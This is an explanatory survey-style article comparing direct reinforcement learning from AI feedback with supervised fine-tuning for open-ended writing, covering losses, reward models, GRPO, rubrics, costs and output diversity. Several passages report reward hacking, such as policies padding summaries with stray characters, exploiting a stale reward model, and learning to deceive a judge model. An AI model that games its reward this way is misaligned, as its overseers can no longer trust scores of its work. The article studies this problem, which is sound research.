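# Direct reinforcement learning from AI feedback compared with supervised fine-tuning for open-ended text generation

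## Imitation, reinforcement learning and AI judges

Direct reinforcement learning from AI feedback (d-RLAIF) trains a language model by having a second model, the judge, score each text it produces, and making high-scoring texts more likely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an older and simpler method, trains the model to produce answers like the examples it is given. Developers use both methods to turn a raw language model into an assistant, a summarizer or a writer of stories. The two are hardest to compare on tasks such as fiction, jokes and advice, which have no single right answer.

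A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and it generates text by drawing one token after another. Its first training, called pretraining, uses a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and makes it good at continuing documents but not necessarily at following requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a pretrained model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions about capitals. Given "Write a two-sentence story about a doctor", such a model might well continue with other writing exercises. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning are the two main tools for changing this behavior. In both, the model being trained is usually called the policy.

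### Learning from examples

In SFT a teacher, who may be a person or another model, writes answers to a set of prompts. For the doctor prompt the teacher might supply: "Dr. Osei told the boy that the needle would not hurt. It was the one lie she allowed herself each day." Training then adjusts the policy's parameters so that this answer becomes more probable. With N examples, each consisting of a prompt $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, the quantity to minimize is

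$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. In words, the loss is the average negative log-probability of the example answers. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it, so the model in effect learns to predict the teacher's next token again and again. A token to which it already gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. As Lambert explains, this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers usually leave out the tokens of the prompt, so that the model learns to answer requests and does not learn to predict them.

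Supervised fine-tuning is stable and takes little compute, but its loss measures likeness to the example, which is only loosely related to quality. If one change to a story replaces "boy" with "girl" and another weakens the ending, the loss scores both by token probabilities, regardless of how they affect the story. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) describe token-by-token imitation as an indirect proxy for qualities of the whole answer, but acknowledge that a model can learn coherence or accuracy this way if the examples contain enough of it.

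In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and found that the loss of their SFT models on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass through the data. They trained for 16 passes, and human ratings of the answers kept improving after the first, so stopping at the lowest loss would have produced a worse model.

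A second difficulty is that the policy always continues the teacher's text during training, but in use it has to continue its own. If it opens a story in a way no teacher would have, it then has to continue a kind of text it was not trained to continue, and further mistakes become more likely. These mistakes have much more room to build up in a novel chapter than in two sentences.

### Learning from scores

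Reinforcement learning doesn't need an example answer. The policy generates several doctor stories, each story gets a numerical reward, and training raises the probability of stories that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) use a simple algorithm of this type, REINFORCE, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Its update for a sampled story is the SFT update on that story multiplied by a weight, which is the actual reward minus the reward that a separate estimator predicted. SFT is the case where the teacher wrote all the texts and every weight is one.

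Because the weight on a sample can be negative, reinforcement learning can push the policy away from bad text, whereas SFT can only push it towards good examples. Reinforcement learning also doesn't require anyone to write the story that the policy should have written. But it can only strengthen what the policy samples. If the policy never produces a doctor story with a surprising second sentence, no scoring scheme will directly reward one.

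For several years, people were the standard source of the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains with those predictions as its reward. Ouyang and colleagues established the procedure that later work followed. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations for SFT on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts and needed no further human labels.

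The model in the middle of this pipeline, the reward model, usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical description of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a rater choosing answer $y_1$ over answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

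If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A two-point lead raises an answer's chance to 88%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. To fit the reward model, developers minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The trained network can score any doctor story, including stories that no person has read.

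The formula puts all answers to a prompt on one scale, which is a strong assumption for fiction. Suppose half of the raters prefer a grim doctor story and the other half prefer a funny one. The best fit gives the two stories equal scores, as it would if nobody could tell them apart. Such disagreement is common. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time across all kinds of prompts, many of which depend less on taste than stories do.

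In the last step, the policy trains on the reward model's scores minus a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each story the policy samples, the training procedure compares the story's probability under the current policy with its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model from which the run began. The penalty grows as the policy favors text that the reference model would rarely produce. A single setting controls the penalty's strength, and higher values keep the policy closer to its starting point but leave it less room to increase its reward.

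The penalty is there because the reward model only estimates what people like. If the reward model overrates stories that end in tears, a policy trained without the penalty would come to end every story that way, and might in time produce strings of sentimental phrases that no reader would call a story. Lee and colleagues describe the penalty as protection against this problem, generally called reward hacking, in which the policy earns high rewards with poor or unnatural language. However, a change that improves the stories incurs the same penalty as one that exploits the reward model if both move the probabilities equally far. A tearful ending that was already fairly common under the reference model incurs very little penalty.

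### From human raters to AI feedback

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, but a language model that can answer questions can also judge which of two texts is better. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic were the first to use such judgments in a large training run, and they coined the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without any human labels for harmfulness.

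The first stage used imitation. A model that was already helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticized and rewrote its answers in line with 16 principles that the researchers had written. The researchers then used SFT to train a pretrained model on the revised answers. In the second stage, this new model produced two answers to each prompt. Another model received both answers, along with one of 16 principles for comparing them, and had to pick the better one. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label.

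This produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted one reward model to the whole set, and ran reinforcement learning on it. The first RLAIF system was therefore a hybrid, with AI labels covering the part of the task that had written principles. Crowdworkers found the resulting models significantly more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. But when trained too much, the models began to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to hostile prompts. Such sentences are harmless individually but become a defect when repeated across answers, which a judge that reads one answer at a time cannot detect.

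That run combined both kinds of label, so it could not show whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Lee and colleagues at Google compared the two directly by training one policy with a reward model fitted to human preferences and another with a reward model fitted to AI preferences. Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy in 50% of comparisons for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither significantly different from an even split. Lee and colleagues also introduced d-RLAIF, which drops the reward model and uses the AI judge's score of each new output as the reward.

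Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. This difference matters for training because random errors tend to cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but a consistent preference for, say, ornate prose does not, and reinforcement learning will lead the policy towards it.

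### Why open-ended tasks are hard for both methods

An open-ended task has many acceptable answers and no rule that can check them. In the doctor story, a program can count the sentences and check that a doctor appears, but it can't verify that the story is worth reading. By contrast, a rule can compare the final answer to an arithmetic problem with the correct one, so a policy that earns the reward has at least got the answer right.

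Open-ended tasks are a large part of what people want from language models. Contractors who sorted the customer prompts used for InstructGPT classed about 57% as open-ended generation or brainstorming, and roughly 18% as classification or question answering. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal.

SFT needs examples of good stories, and few people can write them. Even an excellent story is only one of a vast number of possible stories, and it reflects its author's habits as well as having its own merits. Srivastava and Aggarwal give humor as an example of a quality that is hard to define with a labeled dataset but that people's preferences between outputs can capture. Most readers can tell which of two jokes is funnier even if they couldn't write either, and this is the best general reason to expect reinforcement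 learning to do well at open-ended text generation.

That reason holds only if the score is trustworthy. The reward for a story is a person's opinion or a model's approximation of such opinions, and there is no answer key to check it against. One remedy is a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge applies to each output. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Some items are hard rules, such as that there must be exactly five artifacts, and others are principles, such as that the language should stimulate curiosity. Such a rubric makes part of the task nearly checkable and leaves the rest to judgment. For the doctor story, a rubric could include "the second sentence changes the meaning of the first", which is more definite than "the story is good". But a judge would still have to decide whether the change is any good, and a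 policy could satisfy the criterion with the same twist every time.

### What "alternative to SFT" can mean

Replacing SFT entirely would mean training a pretrained model with judge-scored reinforcement learning alone. This is rare for open-ended writing, though something similar works where a rule can check the answer. Lambert notes that pretrained models with no other post-training can learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems. In open-ended writing, if the policy answers the doctor prompt with more prompts, the judge has only bad texts to choose from. Bai and colleagues give a similar reason for their supervised stage, which moved the model's answers into a useful range first and so shortened the reinforcement learning.

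Nearly every reinforcement learning run begins with a model that has already learned by imitation. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from its SFT model. For summaries, Lee and colleagues started from a model they had fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts, and for dialogue they started from a general instruction-tuned model, which had already been through SFT on requests and answers. Lambert states that modern models trained with RLHF always go through instruction tuning first. A developer therefore starts with a model that can already write a passable doctor story, and can either collect more and better stories for it to imitate or have a judge score the stories it produces.

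Rejection sampling is a middle ground between the two. The policy generates many stories, a reward model selects the best, and the policy then trains on those with ordinary SFT. The policy therefore learns the reward model's preferences through an imitation loss.

In papers on reinforcement learning, the "SFT baseline" is very often the model from which the reinforcement learning run started. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its SFT baseline about 73% of the time, which is good evidence that the further training helped. This result doesn't show how much the SFT model would have improved if OpenAI had spent the same additional effort on better demonstrations.

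## How direct RLAIF works, step by step

A d-RLAIF run needs a policy that can already write passable answers, a set of prompts without example answers, and a judge with scoring instructions. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the judge scores the answers, and training uses the scores to update the policy before the next batch. Lee and colleagues ran this loop on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and writing helpful dialogue.

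### Turning a judgment into a number

In both runs, the judge was an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the three Google models in the experiments, with no special training in rating text. For summaries, the prompt described an expert rater who scores from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). It then gave the Reddit post and the new summary, and ended with "SCORE:". For dialogue, the scale ran from 1 (useless and dishonest) to 10 (perfectly helpful and honest).

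Lee and colleagues did not have the judge write out a score. They took the probabilities it gave to the ten possible scores as its next token, divided them by their sum so that they added up to 1, and computed the expected score:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x, y)$$

Suppose the judge assigns probabilities to four scores for a two-sentence story about a doctor, with 0.1 on a score of 6, 0.3 on 7, 0.4 on 8 and 0.2 on 9. The expected score is 0.6 + 2.1 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 7.7. Lee and colleagues rescaled the score to lie between -1 and 1 but did not give the formula. If the rescaling is linear, $r = 2(s-1)/9 - 1$, the reward is about 0.49.

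The expected score picks up differences that a written score would miss. If a small revision to the story moves 0.1 of the probability from 7 to 9, the most likely score stays at 8, but the expected score rises to 7.9. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still uses the expected score for this reason, on a scale from 0 to 9.

Averaging also discards how widely the judge's probabilities are spread. If the judge puts half its probability on 5 and half on 10, the story scores 7.5, the same as if the probability were split evenly between 7 and 8. A strange story that the judge might rate as either poor or perfect can therefore earn the same reward as a competent, unremarkable one.

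### Updating the policy

The update is REINFORCE, with a separate weight for each token. The judge scores only the finished text, so all its tokens share one reward $r$, but a second network, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, makes a new prediction of that reward before each token:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \big(r - V(x, y_{<t})\big) \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $V$ is the prediction and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. If the network predicts 0.35 from the prompt alone, the first token of the doctor story gets a weight of 0.49 - 0.35 = 0.14 and becomes more probable. If the first sentence raises the prediction to 0.55, the first token of the second sentence gets a weight of 0.49 - 0.55 = -0.06 and becomes less probable. A single score for the whole story can thus make one sentence more probable and another less probable, provided that the predictions are good.

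The KL penalty enters through the full objective, which the policy maximizes on average over its own outputs:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\beta)\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})\big]$$

Lee and colleagues set β to 0.05. At that setting, a divergence of 2 gives the policy a penalty of 0.1, about as much as it would gain from an extra half point on the judge's ten-point scale.

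The researchers chose the final model from four versions from the run that scored well on held-out prompts. Rather than rely on the reward alone, they had a language model compare the versions' outputs with those of the SFT model, and they read a dozen examples themselves. Policies trained with reinforcement learning tended to end summaries with superfluous periods and spaces. The researchers suspected that this was a mild form of reward hacking and removed the extra characters.

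### Why a separate reward model goes stale

In canonical RLAIF, the judge finishes its comparisons before reinforcement learning starts, and after that only the reward model scores the policy's outputs. Like Bai and colleagues, Lee and colleagues used the judge's probabilities for the two options as the label. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, because the judges tended to favor one position. PaLM 2 XS chose the same position both times for 56% of pairs, and the much larger PaLM 2 L did so for 18%.

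The reward model is in effect a compressed copy of the judge, reliable only for text similar to its training data. As the policy learns, its outputs move away from that data, and the reward model becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale". In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish between a mismatch that exists from the start, if other models wrote the outputs in the comparisons, and one that grows as training changes the policy.

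Suppose the stories in the comparisons are plain, and the better one in each pair usually has one more vivid detail. The reward model learns to score vivid detail highly. After thousands of updates, the policy puts five vivid details into every sentence. No comparison covered stories like these, so the reward model may extend the trend and score them even higher. Developers can periodically collect new comparisons from the latest policy and retrain the reward model, but this takes time. In d-RLAIF, the judge evaluates the overloaded story directly and can lower its score for the excess detail.

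Raters preferred d-RLAIF's summaries in 60% of comparisons with those of a canonical RLAIF policy that used the same judge. Lee and colleagues suspect that avoiding both staleness and copying errors helped, but their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

A direct judge is still a fixed network, and the policy can move toward text that the judge scores wrongly. The judge's broad earlier training helps protect against this, but less so if developers specialize the judge. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples of text from models other than the policy, with scores from gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from OpenAI. Such a judge can become less accurate as the policy's output changes, just as a reward model can, and Liu and colleagues use the term "LLM-judge" for both.

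### Scoring outputs against one another

The network that predicts rewards takes memory and training of its own. Later judge-scored runs mostly replace it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Lambert traces to DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning. The policy writes a group of G outputs for the same prompt, and the advantage of each output, meaning the weight on its update, comes from comparing its reward with the others:

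$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Four doctor stories with expected scores of 7.7, 6.9, 7.1 and 8.3 have a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.55, so their advantages are about 0.37, -1.10, -0.73 and 1.46. Training raises the probability of the last story most and lowers the probability of the two weakest. The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models. Dividing by one less than the group size gives advantages of 0.32, -0.95, -0.63 and 1.26. Rescaling the scores to lie between -1 and 1 doesn't change the advantages, because a linear rescaling cancels out of the formula.

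A story's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. Four bad stories with scores of 2.7, 1.9, 2.1 and 3.3 would get the same advantages as the four good ones. A story with a score of 7.7 becomes less probable if the others in its group average 8. Lambert notes that GRPO therefore tends to use many samples per prompt. Liu and colleagues sample eight.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to groups with little variation, as Lambert points out, and this matters for open-ended tasks. If four stories score 7.48, 7.50, 7.50 and 7.52, the best and the worst get advantages of 1.41 and -1.41, nearly as large as in the first example, where the scores spread over 1.4 points. The 0.04-point difference may be only noise in the judge's probabilities, but it changes the policy almost as much. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator,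 as *OR Else* (2026) describes, to prevent division by zero, but a very small constant hardly weakens this effect.

Standard GRPO also divides each output's contribution by its length. Each token in a long bad story is then penalized less than each token in a short bad one, which can make outputs grow longer. *OR Else* credits work on a variant named Dr. GRPO with identifying a length bias and correcting the objective.

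GRPO usually updates the policy several times on each batch of outputs (four times in Liu and colleagues' policy training), so by the last update the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. GRPO therefore limits how far one batch can change a token's probability. Once a token in a good output is, say, 30% more probable than when it was sampled, raising its probability further does not improve the training objective. A similar limit applies to tokens in bad outputs. These limits are separate from the KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues left out because it did not improve their results.

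### Other ways to ask the judge

Few later papers use the name d-RLAIF, though *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) takes rewards directly from a reasoning model, calls the method RLLM and classes it as a special case of RLAIF. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes what is effectively d-RLAIF as a baseline under the name Direct-Likert, in which the reward is a judge's rating from 1 to 10, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

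Gunjal and colleagues wanted to improve on that baseline with rubrics. For each prompt a strong model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, with a reference answer as a guide. In the explicit version of their method, the judge decides whether an output meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. A doctor story that meets one criterion of each kind except the optional one would get 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90. In the implicit version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

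The implicit version did best overall. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, it beat Direct-Likert by up to a relative 31%. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from the match between the reward and the test. Experts also agree on more criteria for medical advice than for short stories.

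A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, gave GPT-4o rubrics that a model had written from the prompt alone. Its accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, fell from 55.6% to 42.9%. Their remedy starts from eight sample answers and splits any criterion that more than two of them meet, since such a criterion does little to distinguish answers. It then removes criteria that duplicate others or favor a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20, and accuracy reached 73.3% with less weight on overlapping criteria. Removing criteria that favor the weaker model is questionable for fiction, because it assumes that the stronger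 model's story is always better.

The simplest reward is a single pass or fail, and with GRPO it produces very uneven updates. If one of eight outputs passes, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get -0.38. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Averaging many pass-or-fail verdicts gives a finer scale. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for research plans, with ten criteria specific to each plan and a set of general ones. The specific criteria make up 70% of the reward.

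In PaperGym, a frozen copy of the starting model grades the policy's outputs. Because the copy never changes, the policy cannot raise its reward by making the judge more lenient. Lee and colleagues had done the same for dialogue. This does not work if the model is too small. Wang and colleagues found that their 1.7-billion-parameter model could not grade plans well enough, so they used a 4-billion-parameter model to grade its plans.

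They also measured how often a policy could meet a criterion by paraphrasing the question. In earlier datasets of research questions, 11.9% to 34.1% of criteria could be inferred from the question alone. Wang and colleagues wrote each question from a paper's goal and background and based the criteria on its method and experiments, which cut the share to 3.7%.

Other methods have the judge compare outputs, on the theory that it is easier to say which of two stories is better than to give either one a mark. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, present such a method for role-playing, named PPR-GDE. It works in five steps:

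1. The policy samples a group of outputs, and the training procedure splits them into random pairs.
2. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and pairs with inconsistent verdicts drop out.
3. Each loser gets a fixed negative reward. Each winner gets a positive one, multiplied by the length of the shortest winner divided by its own length, so a winner twice as long as the shortest gets half the reward.
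4. A second reward goes to outputs whose meaning is far from the average of a small subgroup, in order to limit the loss of diversity.
5. GRPO turns the sum of the two rewards into advantages.

Random pairing adds noise. If the doctor story that deserves 7.7 is paired with the one that deserves 8.3, and the 7.1 story with the 6.9 story, the 7.7 story loses and the 7.1 story wins. The update then favors the third-best story over the second-best. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their pairwise runs by comparing every output with every other and using its share of wins as the reward. Here the shares would be 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which rank the stories correctly but don't show how far apart they are in quality.

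The evidence is mixed on whether comparisons make a better reward than separate scores. With a model of 3 billion parameters, PPR-GDE without its diversity reward scored 4.97 for keeping to a character's style, compared with 4.88 for GRPO with ordinary scores. The difference is small, and the length discount may account for some of it. He and colleagues tested ten judges against human preferences on summaries and assistant replies. In every case they report, separate scores agreed with people more often than direct comparisons did, with GPT-4 reaching 76% and 73% respectively on summaries. Their figure for comparisons averages the accuracy across both orders of presenting the responses, so position bias lowers it, whereas PPR-GDE discards the inconsistent verdicts that this bias produces.

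Developers can also let the judge reason before it scores. Lee and colleagues' d-RLAIF prompt had the judge give its score first, whereas Liu and colleagues trained judges to write an assessment before scoring. These assessments averaged 43 tokens at the lowest level of effort and 982 at the highest. The score probabilities then depend on what the judge wrote, so the same story can get a different reward if it is judged again. Higher effort brought the judges' scores closer to gpt-oss-120b's, but some of the policies trained with these judges learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b as well.

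### Replacing the reinforcement learning update

Two related methods keep the fresh judgments of d-RLAIF but replace the reinforcement learning step. In online AI feedback (OAIF), the method of Guo and colleagues, the current policy writes two outputs, a judge picks one, and the policy trains directly on that choice. One of the losses they use is direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

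This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model, with the reward replaced by β times the log of the ratio between the output's current probability and its probability after SFT. In effect, the policy serves as its own reward model. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so it has the same problem with outdated data as canonical RLAIF. OAIF instead collects a new comparison at each step.

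Guo and colleagues also showed that a developer can easily change the objective by editing the judge's prompt. When they instructed the judge to prefer shorter answers, the policy's average output fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. With canonical RLAIF, the same change would have required new labels and a new reward model.

Direct Advantage Regression, the method of He and colleagues, is even closer to imitation. The policy samples several outputs, the judge scores them, and the policy trains on all of them with the SFT loss, each with a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage. A second factor in the weight keeps the policy near the reference model. Without that factor, the four doctor stories would have weights of about 1.4, 0.33, 0.48 and 4.3 at one possible setting. Because all the weights are positive, the method imitates even the worst story a little, whereas GRPO would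 push the policy away from it.

### What the judging costs

The judge must evaluate every output that the policy samples. This takes little compute if the judge only has to supply its next-token probabilities, because it processes the text once, as a reward model of the same size would. It takes more if the judge is larger, reasons at length or checks many criteria. The number of calls also varies considerably between methods, as the following count for a single prompt with eight sampled outputs shows.

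| What the judge does | Calls for eight outputs |
|---|---|
| Scores each output once, with or without a rubric | 8 |
| Compares random pairs in both orders (Cao and colleagues) | 8 |
| Compares every possible pair in one order | 28 |
| Checks ten criteria per output, one call for each | 80 |

Liu and colleagues found that training took roughly six times as long when the judge compared every pair of responses as when it scored each response separately. Even with separate scores, they used four machines with eight A100 GPUs each to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and four more such machines to run the reasoning judges. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 GPU-hours, half of them for judging.

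Running the judge on every new output takes compute, which limits how strong a judge developers can use. Lee and colleagues chose PaLM 2 XS for d-RLAIF to save compute, although on summaries it agreed with human preferences only 63% of the time, against 78% for PaLM 2 L. In canonical RLAIF, the larger model labels a fixed dataset once and is then no longer needed. Developers may therefore have to choose between a weak judge that reads every new output and a reward model trained on a strong judge's labels, which becomes outdated as the policy changes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes the same difficulty with newer models. The policy, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote plans for alignment experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5, with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, stood in for an expert judge. The paper treats training directly on Opus's scores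 as the upper limit on performance, but not as a practical method.

The common claim that AI feedback is more than ten times cheaper than human feedback comes from Lee and colleagues, who estimated that an AI preference label costs $0.06 and a human one $0.67. They used 2023 prices for GPT-4 and Google's annotation service, and left out the cost of training annotators or hiring experts. Lambert has more recently estimated that human feedback costs over a hundred times as much as AI feedback.

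Both estimates give the price of one label, but d-RLAIF needs many judgments. Lee and colleagues trained for eight passes over about 117,000 posts. If the policy wrote one summary per post in each pass, the judge scored about 935,000 summaries. By comparison, labeling all 92,000 of their summary pairs in both orders would take 184,000 calls. The scores are also hard to reuse, because each applies to a text that one version of the policy wrote. A teacher's example answers cost more each, but a developer can reuse them to train later models.

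## What theory predicts for quality and diversity

With unlimited data, capacity and training, SFT would reproduce the teacher's distribution of answers, and KL-penalized reinforcement learning would produce the reference model's distribution reweighted by the rewards. Real training runs don't reach these optima, but they show the direction in which each method moves the model.

### What imitation converges to

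Suppose a teacher answers the doctor prompt with one of three stories: a sad one 50% of the time, a funny one 30% and a strange one 20%. Over many such answers, the average SFT loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $H(p)$ is its entropy, which measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can only reduce the second term, the forward KL divergence. This term is zero when the policy gives every answer the same probability as the teacher. In the example, the lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy, 1.03. A policy that produced the sad story 98% of the time and the others 1% each would have a loss of 2.31, because the loss is large when the teacher produces an answer that the policy gives little probability.

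Imitation copies the teacher's variety and faults in the same proportions. If a fifth of the teacher's stories end on a cliché, a fifth of the policy's will too, and the policy's average quality will equal the teacher's.

Forward KL also penalizes only lightly any bad text that the teacher never writes. If a policy produces broken stories 10% of the time and otherwise matches the teacher exactly, its total loss over all the tokens of a story is only 0.105 above the minimum (the negative logarithm of 0.9). Readers would certainly notice the broken stories, and a judge that scores the policy's own samples would detect them too. A small policy that lacks the capacity to match a strong teacher can easily make such errors.

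Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turned the argument about variety into a bound. They measure variety by the collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent answers to one prompt are the same. For the teacher above it is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and its inverse, 2.6, is the effective number of answers. They proved that

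$$|C(p) - C(\pi_\theta)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)}$$

and that the same holds if a graded measure of similarity replaces exact matches. A policy whose loss is close enough to the minimum can't be much more or less varied than its teacher.

They also fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, the median collision probabilities of three of the models were 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human respondents. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey.

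The bound is much weaker for stories than for survey answers, which come from a short list of options. It is informative only while the total divergence is below 1, and the divergence adds up over tokens. A 50-token story reaches that limit when the average excess loss is 0.02 per token, and a 1,000-token story reaches it at 0.001. Skobelev and colleagues concede that the bound gives no useful figure for the computer programs in another of their experiments, which can be hundreds of tokens long. Even so, fine-tuning also moved the variety of those programs towards the human level.

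### Why imitation can still narrow the output

With few examples, fine-tuning reduces variety even when its errors average out to zero. Suppose a teacher tells two stories equally often, and a developer fits two policies to separate small samples. One policy tells the stories in a 70 to 30 ratio and the other in a 30 to 70 ratio. Their average matches the teacher, but each policy repeats itself with probability 0.58, compared with 0.5 for the teacher. In the analysis by Skobelev and colleagues, this random error always adds repetition, and so does the square of any systematic error. A third term depends on how the systematic error correlates with the answers the teacher gives most often. It can increase or decrease repetition, so a policy can also end up too varied. After a little fine-tuning, one model that began close to human variety on a US survey repeated itself 2.2 times as often as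 people did, and it recovered only with more data.

Many SFT datasets contain only one answer per prompt, which makes the problem worse for open-ended tasks. A policy trained on one story about a doctor has to learn from other prompts that many other stories would have been acceptable.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, propose two reasons why fine-tuning narrows a model's output. The first is neglect of rare patterns. In a small dataset, common phrasings and structures dominate the updates, so the model learns little from the unusual ones. The second is forgetting. Each update raises the probability of the example's token at the expense of all other tokens, including many that pretraining had rightly made plausible.

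To test this, they replaced the SFT loss with alternatives aimed at each cause. Focal loss multiplies a token's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the policy gives that token. With γ = 2, a token with probability 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one with probability 0.1 keeps 81%, so training concentrates on what the policy has not yet learned. GEM, the second loss, limits forgetting by restricting how much probability moves away from other tokens. Both losses produced more varied stories than ordinary SFT, and their combination, TOFU, produced more varied stories than either alone. These results support the two proposed causes only indirectly, because both losses also discourage confident predictions in general, which would increase variety regardless of what had reduced it.

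Klypa and Cherednichenko measure narrowing against the pretrained model, whereas Skobelev and colleagues measure it against the teacher. If the teacher has a narrow range, a policy can imitate it perfectly and still become much less varied than the pretrained model. This may partly explain Klypa and Cherednichenko's result, since they trained mainly on Alpaca, a dataset of answers written by a GPT-3.5 model. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, also blame the standard loss for concentrating on particular response patterns, which they say leaves reinforcement learning with less to explore.

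### What judge-scored training converges to

For one prompt, the KL-penalized objective, with penalty weight β, can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

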